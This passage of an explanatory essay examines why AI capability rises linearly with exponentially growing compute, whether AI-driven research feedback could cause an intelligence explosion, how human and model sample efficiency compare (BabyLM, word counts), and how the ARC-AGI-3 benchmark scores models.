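where a is the starting level. Each tenfold increase takes about 1.4 years and adds the same amount, so capability rises in a straight line while compute grows exponentially. Five such steps take about seven years and 100,000 times the compute. Someone who expected exponential improvement might conclude that AI had stalled, even though the gains were arriving as regularly as before.

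The actual inputs have grown at roughly this rate. Cunningham of METR and eight other economists cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Suleyman's trillionfold increase over sixteen years works out at 5.6-fold a year. Researchers have also improved the algorithms, so reaching a given level of performance takes less compute each year. A 2024 estimate puts this gain at threefold a year for training on text. Combined with 4.5-fold growth in compute, that is equivalent to about 13.5 times as much compute every year.

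The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, provides a check on these figures. Cunningham and colleagues find that the index rises by about 15 points when compute grows tenfold. A 13.5-fold increase each year should therefore add about 17 points a year, and the best score has risen by roughly 14 points a year since September 2024. The agreement is rough, and there is little data on the compute used for recent models, but logarithmic returns on exponential inputs seem to explain most of the straight line.

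Algorithmic progress is the less certain of the two inputs. Estimates for the whole process of building a model, not just training on text, range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year. Part of this progress may also depend on growing compute. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms for training on text improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some new methods evidently help only in very large models. If companies stopped building larger models, they would lose the gains from those methods as well as the gains from compute.

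### How long can the inputs keep growing?

On this account, progress stays linear only while compute grows exponentially. Training compute has been growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year, its share of that capacity rises by about a third each year. At these rates, a run that used 1% of the world's capacity today would need all of it in about 15 years, and something else would run out before the supply of chips did.

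A company can also move chips to final training from other uses, but only once. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute for final training and 90% for experiments. Moving everything to final training would allow a tenfold increase, equal to 1.4 years of growth at the rate of fivefold per year. It would also end the experiments that produce better algorithms.

Money looks like a nearer limit. A training budget of one billion dollars that tripled every year would reach 243 billion after five years and 59 trillion after ten, more than the annual output of the United States. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still finance most of their spending, so budgets depend on what investors expect. If budgets stopped growing and chips gave twice as much compute per dollar every two years, as Moore's law would suggest, each tenfold increase in compute would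 take 6.6 years instead of 1.4. Capability would still rise linearly, but about a fifth as fast.

Power and planning permission could slow growth earlier. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Economist report that local opposition got at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, the cancelled projects were worth 85 billion dollars.

Some sceptics worry most about data. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an older post on an effective altruism forum, supposes that AI companies already train on a tenth of all books and internet text, so the rest would bring only a small improvement. The Chinchilla formula supports this, since training on ten times as much text would shrink the data term by only about half (48% with the original β and 57% with the corrected one).

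The limit on text does not imply, as the post concludes, that AI will level off near the ability of a very intelligent person who remembers everything humanity has written. As a reader replied, a scaling law describes one kind of algorithm, and another kind might learn more from the same text. The post also grants that programs can generate their own experience in games such as chess and Go, because a computer can simulate the whole game. Programming and mathematics are now partly like these games, because software can check a model's answers. The post's argument is more convincing for fields where each result requires an experiment on patients or materials.

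### When improvements speed up further improvements

In the calculation above, people supply the growing inputs and AI is only the product. If AI also helps to produce better AI, the speed of progress depends on the level already reached. Economists often write this as

dA/dt = c × A^φ.

Here A is the level of the technology, such as algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The constant c stands for the resources researchers put in, and φ (phi) sets how much the present level speeds up further progress. The table starts at A = 1, with c = 0.1 per year.

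| φ | Growth | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 1.50 | 1.90 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | Between linear and exponential | 1.56 | 2.10 | 4.00 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.39 |
| 2 | Infinite in year 10 | 2.00 | 10.00 | – |

With φ = 2, the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the one after that 1.25. These times never add up to more than 10 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a decade. Any φ above 1 likewise gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation would stop holding once chips, power or something else ran short. But progress could become very fast before that point.

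I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion was that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one. That is a reason to think φ is above zero, but his description fits every row of the table with a positive φ. At φ = 0.5, each improvement speeds up the next, but the doublings still take 8, then 12, then 17 years because each requires a larger gain than the last. For an intelligence explosion, the ability to make improvements has to grow faster than their difficulty.

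*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, studied research in other fields, from agriculture to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from it that φ is well below 1 in such industries. Chips still improved exponentially for decades because the industry kept increasing its research effort, c, and growth in c can make up for a low φ. The same may be true of AI, since the staff of the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year. If so, the exponential growth in algorithmic efficiency reflects how fast companies have been hiring and buying chips, and would fade if they stopped.

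AI could change this by supplying the research effort. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that hundreds of millions of AI researchers will compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. This does not require φ to exceed 1, because so many new researchers would raise c enormously. But researchers also need chips for their experiments. If a laboratory can run only 100 large experiments at a time, a million extra researchers can choose those experiments more carefully but cannot run more of them at once. One of the main disputes is how far better ideas can replace experiments, and the study that Cunningham and colleagues cite on this question was inconclusive.

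### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop with three links. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself, without more staff or chips, if the strengths of the three links multiply to more than 1.

They can estimate two of the links. They set the return on research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The link from algorithms to capability is the 6.5 index points mentioned earlier. The remaining link, from capability to research effort, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means a model that scores one point higher on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. At that threshold, an advance that doubles algorithmic efficiency also doubles research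 effort, which is enough to produce the next doubling.

The available evidence suggests a figure lower than 15% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would require a more than ninefold gain. At 9%, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by about half, which is not enough to sustain an acceleration.

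This conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. The 9% is an average over the whole period. If the entire gain came with the last eight index points, recent models added 19% per point and the loop was already above the threshold. An equally large correction could lower the figure, because AI mostly speeds up people's work, not the experiments. Salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people's work counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in that work raises total effort by only 59%, or about 3% per index point.

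The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort triples, the threshold falls to between 7% and 8%, below the observed 9%. But the estimate of threefold efficiency growth fits better, because tenfold growth, combined with the growth in compute, would imply a rise of about 25 index points a year, far more than the actual 14.

In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration a very loose first draft. They do not think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

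Most of the evidence on how much AI contributes to research comes from the companies themselves. The following figures all appear in the review by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Measure | Figure | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain, as estimated by Anthropic's staff | About fourfold | Anthropic, self-reported |
| Productivity gain, as estimated by technical workers | 1.4- to 2-fold | METR, from workers' self-reports |
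| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About eightfold | Anthropic, self-reported |
| Research decisions on which Claude beat human researchers | 50% for 2025 models, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, self-reported |
| Share of research compute that runs AI coding tools, over six months | Up a hundredfold | OpenAI, self-reported |

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Writing eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much research, since a program can be longer without being better. OpenAI's figure shows rapid adoption but not the resulting share, since a hundredfold rise could be from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. Every row with an earlier figure for comparison shows an increase, so the upward direction is more believable than the size of any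 one increase.

METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 is closer to an outside check, but it doesn't show whether feedback caused the change. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains the difficulty with a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. Suppose this number is 0.6 and researchers make an improvement worth 10 units. It leads to another 6 units, then 3.6, and so on, for a total of 25. At 1.2, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and keep growing. Someone who sees only the first two or three terms can easily mistake one series for the other, particularly if the company is also buying more chips.

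Ramez Naam found that AI's progress on real research tasks at OpenAI lags behind METR's trend, which suggests a weaker feedback loop. Benchmarks may therefore overstate how much models add to research. This evidence is also self-reported, and OpenAI chose the tasks, but the results are less flattering to the company than most self-reported results.

### Bottlenecks and spurts

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects automation to spread through research because much of the work consists of short tasks. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), he lists cleaning data, reading data and launching experiments, which might each take a person a few hours. The best models can now handle tasks of that length. He gives a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His company would benefit if investors believed him, but his description of the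 work is plausible.

Automating the short jobs has limited effect if people still have to do the rest. If the short jobs take up 80% of a researcher's time and AI does them instantly, the researcher works five times as fast, and no further improvement at those jobs will help. The remaining 20% might include choosing which question to study, the kind of judgement METR found models weak at.

The same arithmetic applies to algorithms. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it a thousand times cheaper cuts the total by just under 50%. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI is likely to cause growth spurts,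 in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI learns to improve the remaining parts.

A spurt could also be confined to AI research. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that even fully automated research would not quickly produce a system better than people at everything. He claims that mastering almost any task takes practice. For most kinds of work, AI companies do not have the data a model would need to practise, and often no such data exists. For example, nobody has recorded every conversation in which a good head teacher settled a dispute. Learning more from each example does not help when there are no examples, and Reed doubts that simulations can fill the gap, partly because automated researchers could not judge success at tasks they do not yet understand.

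Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but they think the first could lead to the second. An AI system that was good only at AI research might discover how to build models that learn from few examples and keep learning while people use them. Such models could collect the missing experience on the job, as a new head teacher does. They would still have to wait for the results, some of which take years, however quickly the next model can be trained.

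## How much experience does it take to learn from scratch?

How quickly a model could pick up missing experience on the job depends on its sample efficiency, which is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People seem to be far more sample-efficient than current models. They become competent adults after hearing and reading a few hundred million words, while companies train frontier models on tens of trillions or more.

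### Words in a lifetime

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, compares the number of words a person takes in by adulthood with the training data of frontier models. He assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Reaching that total takes 100,000 hours, or about 15 hours a day for 18 years. He estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference close to a millionfold.

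His figures allow a wide range of ratios. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human total and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. The ratio reaches a million only at 200 trillion. (He also counts each word as one token, although many words take more than one, but this matters little beside the other uncertainties.)

Small children learn language from much less. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, told MIT Technology Review that toddlers start producing sentences after taking in around 10 to 30 million words (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). Patel's rate gives 22 million words in the first two years, which is within that range. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, calculates a generous upper limit of 105 million words by the age of four, assuming a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours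 a day. It puts the likely figure at least 10 to 100 times lower.

| Learner | Words | Compared with 10 trillion tokens | Compared with 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler forming sentences (Frank) | 10 to 30 million | 330,000 to 1 million times fewer | 3.3 to 10 million times fewer |
| Four-year-old (upper limit) | 105 million | 95,000 times fewer | 950,000 times fewer |
| Adult (Patel) | 200 million | 50,000 times fewer | 500,000 times fewer |

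None of these ratios measures sample efficiency, because the learners do not end up at the same level. A frontier model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions on tax law and organic chemistry, which no toddler and few adults can do, but it can't do things like find a toy under a sofa, which a toddler can. Nobody knows how much text a model would need if it only had to match one ordinary adult.

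Patel's second comparison has a similar problem. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that even with 16 years of experience of the physical world added, this is a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the data that Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars. He gives no figure for the companies' data, but 16 years of waking life is about 93,000 hours, so his estimate implies between 93 million and 930 million hours. Counting only the driving lessons would make the gap almost 5,000 times larger, so the result depends mainly on how much of childhood one treats as preparation for driving. The teenager is also still a beginner after 20 hours, whereas the companies need a car that is safe with nobody at the wheel.

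### Training on a child's share of text

Researchers can avoid the problem of unequal levels by fixing the amount of data and comparing what each learner can do with it. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, takes this approach. Participants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. At Patel's rate, a person takes in 100 million words in nine years and 10 million in less than one.

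*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2025 competition. The organisers' own collection of text includes 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles. Models could go through their text about ten times. Participants submitted 32 models, and the organisers trained others for comparison, including GPT-2 Small (an early OpenAI design) and GPT-BERT (the 2024 winner). The table shows average scores on tests of grammar, world knowledge and reading comprehension.

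| Model | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT (best version) | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Winner in 2025 | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT learned more from 10 million words than GPT-2 Small did from 100 million. A better training method therefore reduced the text needed by more than 90%, at least compared with a GPT-2 that the organisers deliberately trained using a simple method.

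How close such models come to people depends on the test. One test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and a model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. Some models trained on 100 million words did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, which Meta had trained on trillions of tokens. On GLUE, a set of language comprehension tasks, they fell short of both Llama and people. A study that won an award from Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words were far behind children at noticing when a remark breaks the rules of cooperative conversation, for example by being irrelevant.

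Frank said that training GPT-2 on 30 million words gives "a nonsense generator", not a child. The grammar scores don't contradict him, because choosing the better of two sentences is much easier than saying something sensible. The small models also fail to develop in-context learning, a skill that makes large models useful. It means using information in the prompt without changing the model's stored parameters. Earlier research cited by the organisers found that the mechanism behind this skill appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 12 to 25 times what Patel's adult has taken in.

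Text leaves out what children see while people talk to them. To find out how much this adds, researchers trained a model on words and images from a camera worn on one young child's head. The model learned to identify certain objects, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*. According to Science News' *How do babies learn words?*, it also mixed up "hand" and "sand" because most of its pictures of hands came from the beach.

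A language development specialist who had helped collect the recordings told Scientific American that the study was beautiful because it suggests that what a child sees and hears is rich enough to get word learning started. A researcher quoted by Science News concluded more narrowly that the results are "existence proofs" of one way children might learn words. Matching names to objects is only a small part of what a two-year-old can do with language.

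### Learning a rule from fifty examples

Kühl, Goutier and colleagues (2020), in *Human vs. supervised machine learning*, compared people and machines on a much simpler task that neither had seen before. Each example was a grid of nine squares, each black or white. People saw a picture, while the machines received a list of nine ones and zeros. A hidden rule divided the 512 possible grids into two groups, and the learner had to work out which group a new grid belonged to. There were four rules:

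- at least one diagonal is all black
- at least one row is all black
- exactly five squares are black
- the grid is symmetrical about its middle row or column

The experiment compared 44 people with three machine learning algorithms. Learners started with five labelled grids and had to label five new ones. The number of labelled grids later rose to as many as 50. People did about equally well on all four rules but stopped improving after 20 examples. The researchers suggest that people had too much to keep in mind. The algorithms eventually matched or beat people on two of the rules, though they needed more examples to do so. On the other two, they stayed behind because they had trouble combining the squares.

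The people in this study were not learning from scratch. An adult already knows what a diagonal is and what symmetry looks like, while a list of nine numbers doesn't show which squares are neighbours. If the experimenters had shuffled the squares in the same way in every grid, the lists would have been no harder to learn from, but people would no longer have seen any diagonals. Kühl and colleagues cite a similar experiment with an unfamiliar video game. When researchers disguised the game's objects so that players could no longer rely on what they knew about the world, human performance fell drastically, while the machines were affected much less.

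Another way to make the comparison fairer is to give the machines some prior knowledge. In *Comparing supervised learning dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) taught invented objects to people and to image-recognition networks that had already learned from a large photo collection. Both needed similar amounts of data, although people were quicker to recognise the objects in new images. The researchers excluded five of their 12 participants for showing no sign of learning, which makes the human results look better. Much of the human advantage on small tasks may therefore come from earlier learning, but that doesn't explain how people acquired their earlier knowledge from far less text than a language model needs.

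### Evolution, the senses and curiosity

One explanation is that evolution did the early training. A baby would then resemble a model that has already learned from billions of years of data, and it would be unfair to count only what happens after birth. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold such a model. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while frontier models take up terabytes. *AI Learning Efficiency* gives about 700 megabytes. The two figures differ mostly because of how the genome's roughly three billion letters are stored. At one byte per letter they take 3 gigabytes, but two bits per letter are enough because there are only four different letters. Both figures are well below the 12 gigabytes or so of memory that even a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters needs.

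The genome's small size is a good reason to doubt that babies inherit the kind of knowledge that language models store in their parameters, but it doesn't show that evolution contributed little. The program that trains a language model is also tiny compared with the finished model, yet changing a few lines can make learning much faster or slower. Patel agrees, and thinks evolution probably found good settings for learning and good goals for the brain to learn towards, while the learning itself happens within a lifetime. Even if comparing humans with models is unfair, the comparison can still matter in practice, because a company that wants a model to learn a new trade has to find the data it needs.

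A second objection is that words are only a small part of what people take in. Patel estimates that sight, hearing and the other senses would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If a person takes in 10 to 100 billion tokens and a model 10 to 100 trillion, the gap shrinks from at least 50,000-fold to between 100-fold and 10,000-fold.

He answers that people who are blind or deaf miss much of this input but are just as intelligent in general. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), a speculative essay on why brains and neural networks learn so differently, adds that most sensory data are repetitive. Someone sitting in front of a screen receives an enormous amount of light but very little new information. The number of bits received is therefore a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

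These replies show that no single sense explains the gap, but the senses together may still help explain it, since a blind child hears and touches things and a deaf child sees. Patel also argues that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words, but he cites no measurement, and a child in a signing family is surrounded by language too.

Other researchers stress that children choose what to learn from. Professor Rowland, quoted in Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, points out that they crawl towards new toys, put things in their mouths and point at whatever interests them. In theory, choosing can save a lot of data. In the earlier example of finding an alloy's melting point, someone who always tests the middle of the remaining range halves it with every measurement, so ten measurements narrow it about as much as one or two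 thousand random ones.

Children may not choose nearly that well. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* counters that they will watch the same video hundreds of times, and its author's mother remembers her child spending weeks making a video game character jump into the same pit because the sound was funny. These are anecdotes, but experiments with models have not shown a large benefit from interaction either. In 2025, BabyLM added a category in which a model could learn from a larger model's feedback on its writing. The winner scored 54.4, well below the 63.0 that GPT-BERT got from ordinary text. This is only a partial test, because getting feedback is not the same as choosing what to explore.

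### Would a larger model need less text?

Larger models learn more from the same text. Patel notes that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses and estimates that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, a model 20 times as large might learn as efficiently as a person. The Chinchilla formula offers a way to check this because it splits the avoidable loss into a term for model size, A/N^α, and a term for data, B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

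Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. With a fixed budget, a model that is 1% larger has to make do with about 1% less text. The extra size lowers the size term by α%, and the missing text raises the data term by β%. At the best balance, called compute-optimal, the two changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The size term disappears, so the data term can grow until it equals the old sum, with no change in the loss. If D′ is the amount of text the model now needs, then

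B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β,

which gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the original values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is about 8.5, so even an infinitely large model would need more than a tenth of the text. Using 20 times as many parameters, to match Patel's count of synapses, would reduce the text needed by a factor of about 4.5, and both factors are far below 50,000.

The result depends only on the exponents, not on A or B. The next table gives the result for other exponents, including two pairs invented for comparison.

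| Exponents | α | β | Largest possible saving of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1-fold |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1-fold |
| Invented | 0.2 | 0.2 | 32-fold |
| Invented | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,024-fold |

Patel's claim that different constants would not change the nature of the result holds for these three published fits, but not for every possible value. If both exponents were about 0.064, size alone could close a 50,000-fold gap.

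The limit also holds only if the original model was compute-optimal, and companies often train smaller models for longer because smaller models are cheaper to run. Suppose a company uses the same compute to train a model about a quarter of the compute-optimal size on about four times as much text. The size term is then twice the data term, and unlimited parameters would cut the text needed by a factor of 3^(1/0.28), or about 51. Much of that saving comes from undoing the company's decision to use extra text.

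More importantly, the constants describe one family of models, and a new architecture or training method could have different ones. With β at 0.28, a method that cut B to a tenth would help as much as training on 3,700 times more text. With the corrected β, it would still help as much as training on about 540 times more. GPT-BERT's advantage over GPT-2 Small came from its design and training rather than its size, since the version trained on 10 million words had only 31 million parameters, far fewer than GPT-2 Small.

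*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes a more radical change, which is to train extremely large networks with unusually big adjustments on small, varied and carefully chosen datasets. The essay suggests that brains work this way, which would explain why they generalise well but remember so little of what they have seen. Its author thinks the idea is probably wrong. If it worked, the limit of 8.5 would not apply, because the networks would follow a different scaling law.

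### Has the gap narrowed?

BabyLM gives the clearest record of attempts to learn more from less text. One of the winning methods in 2023 remixed sentences from the permitted text to create extra examples, as The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* explains, but a similar method was less successful in 2024. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. In 2025, the winner among models trained on 10 million words chose which words to hide based on how hard they were for the model to predict. It beat GPT-BERT by one point, and no entry trained on 100 million words beat GPT-BERT. Results on these tests had improved greatly by 2024, but progress nearly stalled in 2025.

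More recent work takes similar approaches. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) describes a model trained first on data with particular structures, then on English, Dutch and Chinese. According to the paper, one common measure, the number of tokens a method saves, depends heavily on when training stops. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) tests models that run the same layers repeatedly, so they can use more computation on each word without adding parameters. Computation alone doesn't seem to be enough, because Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relation between a model's training compute and its score in the two text-only categories.

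The 2026 competition keeps the word limits, and *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) confirms that the smaller category still allows ten passes through 10 million words. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced a new category for English, Dutch and Chinese. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best English score in that category by 6 May was 80.75% on BLiMP, where guessing would give 50%. A model trained on 100 million words of French reached 85.97% on a similar test for Quebec French, but the tests contain different sentences, so the scores can't be compared directly.

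For frontier models, the evidence is less direct. Patel doubts that their sample efficiency has improved much in recent years and thinks companies have mainly collected more and better data. He points to an estimate by Epoch AI that openly available models are only four months behind the best closed ones. He argues that competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't copy its designers' training tricks this way, so data must be driving progress. But the gap could also be short because researchers publish their methods or take them to new jobs.

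The threefold yearly improvement in algorithms measures savings in compute, so it doesn't show whether sample efficiency has improved. A company can save compute by choosing better text, or by training a smaller model on more text, which lowers sample efficiency. To separate these effects, researchers would have to train old and new designs on the same text and compare the results, as BabyLM does on a small scale.

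Some researchers think better ways of reading text will not be enough. In March 2026, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik proposed a system that would combine learning by observation with learning by trial and error, and would switch between them on its own. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* compares this to a toddler who watches others, tries something and adjusts at once when it fails. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik acknowledge that trial and error on its own takes enormous amounts of practice, but they hope good observation will reduce the number of trials, as it seems to do in animals.

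## How quickly do trained models learn something new?

An adult who takes up a new card game already knows about suits, taking turns and bluffing. A trained model also brings earlier learning to a new task. How much text it took to train the model is therefore a separate question from how many examples the model needs to learn something new. A company could train a model once on trillions of tokens, and that model could then learn each new task from a handful of examples.

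Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, told MIT Technology Review in May 2023 that large language models learn new tasks extremely quickly once they have been trained. He was answering a long-standing criticism that neural networks learn slowly, while people seem to pick things up almost by magic. If you compare a person with a trained model, he said, the human advantage disappears. The experiment by Huber, Mast and Wichmann, in which people and pretrained image networks needed similar amounts of data to learn invented objects, fits his view.

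François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, had proposed a stricter comparison. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. In simplified form,

intelligence = difficulty of generalisation / (prior knowledge + experience),

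averaged over many tasks. Suppose two learners reach the same skill at an equally difficult new game. One started with 10 units of relevant knowledge and needed 10 units of experience, while the other started with 990 and needed only 5. Hinton's comparison favours the second learner, who needed half as much experience. Chollet's favours the first by a factor of about 50. The units are invented, and nobody knows how to count them for a real person or a frontier model.

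An employer who wants a model to learn the firm's filing system can ignore the resources someone else spent training it. Chollet's question matters more when a task is unlike anything in the training data, because stored knowledge then helps less and the model has to learn the task from the few examples it gets.

### ARC-AGI-3, a test without instructions

Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests based on this definition. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small video games, and players must work out the rules and goal of each for themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, describes a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell and, in some games, undo the last move. In one game, BP35, clicking on a green support removes it, and gravity can pull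 the player upwards.

The designers avoided letters, numbers and symbols such as keys or flowers, so that players need only basic ideas about objects, space, physics and other agents. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The foundation has published 25 games. It uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test companies' models and keeps another 55 for its own competition. The unpublished games are harder than the public ones, and the designers deliberately made them different.

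To set the human standard, the foundation invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, where 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game. Each person got one attempt per game and was prompted to stop after 20 minutes. A typical attempt took 7.4 minutes.

The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that, for each game, at least two of the ten people completed every level. Many games had six or more successful players. The human standard for each level also counts only people who completed it. It is the median number of actions they used, or the higher of the two middle values when the number of people is even.

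### How the scoring works

An action is a move that affects the game. Starting a level again also counts as one, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains, but thinking doesn't. If *h* is the human standard for a level and *a* is the number of actions the AI used, its score for a completed level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

An unfinished level scores zero. (The foundation's paper prints the limit of 1.15 inside the square, which would allow a score of 132%, but its text gives a maximum of 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, gives the formula in the form above.)

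Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the fifth has a weight of 5. The table shows the scoring for an invented game in which an AI completes four levels.

| Level | Weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
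| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | unfinished | 0% | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.9, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 32.7%. A game's score is also capped at the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15 or 66.7%, so excellent play on early levels cannot make up for failing later ones. The final result is the average score across all games.

This AI completed four of the five levels but scored less than a third. Failing the last level, which carries a third of the weight, lowered its score by 33 percentage points, and squaring the efficiency lowered it by about 12 more. An AI that finished every level of every game using twice as many actions as a human would score 25%. The foundation wanted to penalise programs that try every possibility until something works.

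Very low scores mean that a model failed at almost everything. A model that completed only the first of a game's seven levels, as efficiently as people do, would score 1/28, or 3.6%, on that game. If it did this in one game out of seven and failed everywhere else, it would average about 0.5%, which is what the best models scored in March 2026.

### From 0.50% to 62.7% in six months

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported the first scores in March, when models were still compared with the second-best of the ten human players. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%. The foundation then lowered the standard to the middle player, and in the revised paper Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%.

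The table gives scores on the semi-private games in the standard setup. Those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 come from Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

These numbers shouldn't be read as a growth rate of ability. Halving the number of actions taken on a level, from four times the human number to twice, quadruples the level's score from 6% to 25%, and finishing a late level for the first time can add far more than finishing an early one. The scores do show that, in half a year, models went from failing nearly every game to solving many of them.

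Astra's result depends heavily on what carries over from one move to the next. The standard setup shows a model the current state of the game and the notes it saved on earlier turns, but discards its hidden reasoning, the text it generates before answering, after every move. The other setup, called the Provider Adapter, keeps this reasoning between moves and compresses the older parts when the record gets too long, a step known as compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for both setups at different levels of reasoning effort.

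| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 96.7% with its memory intact and no hidden reasoning, but only 62.7% without that memory, even at maximum effort. Oddly, in the standard setup it did better with no hidden reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with no hidden reasoning has to think in its written reply, which the standard setup keeps.

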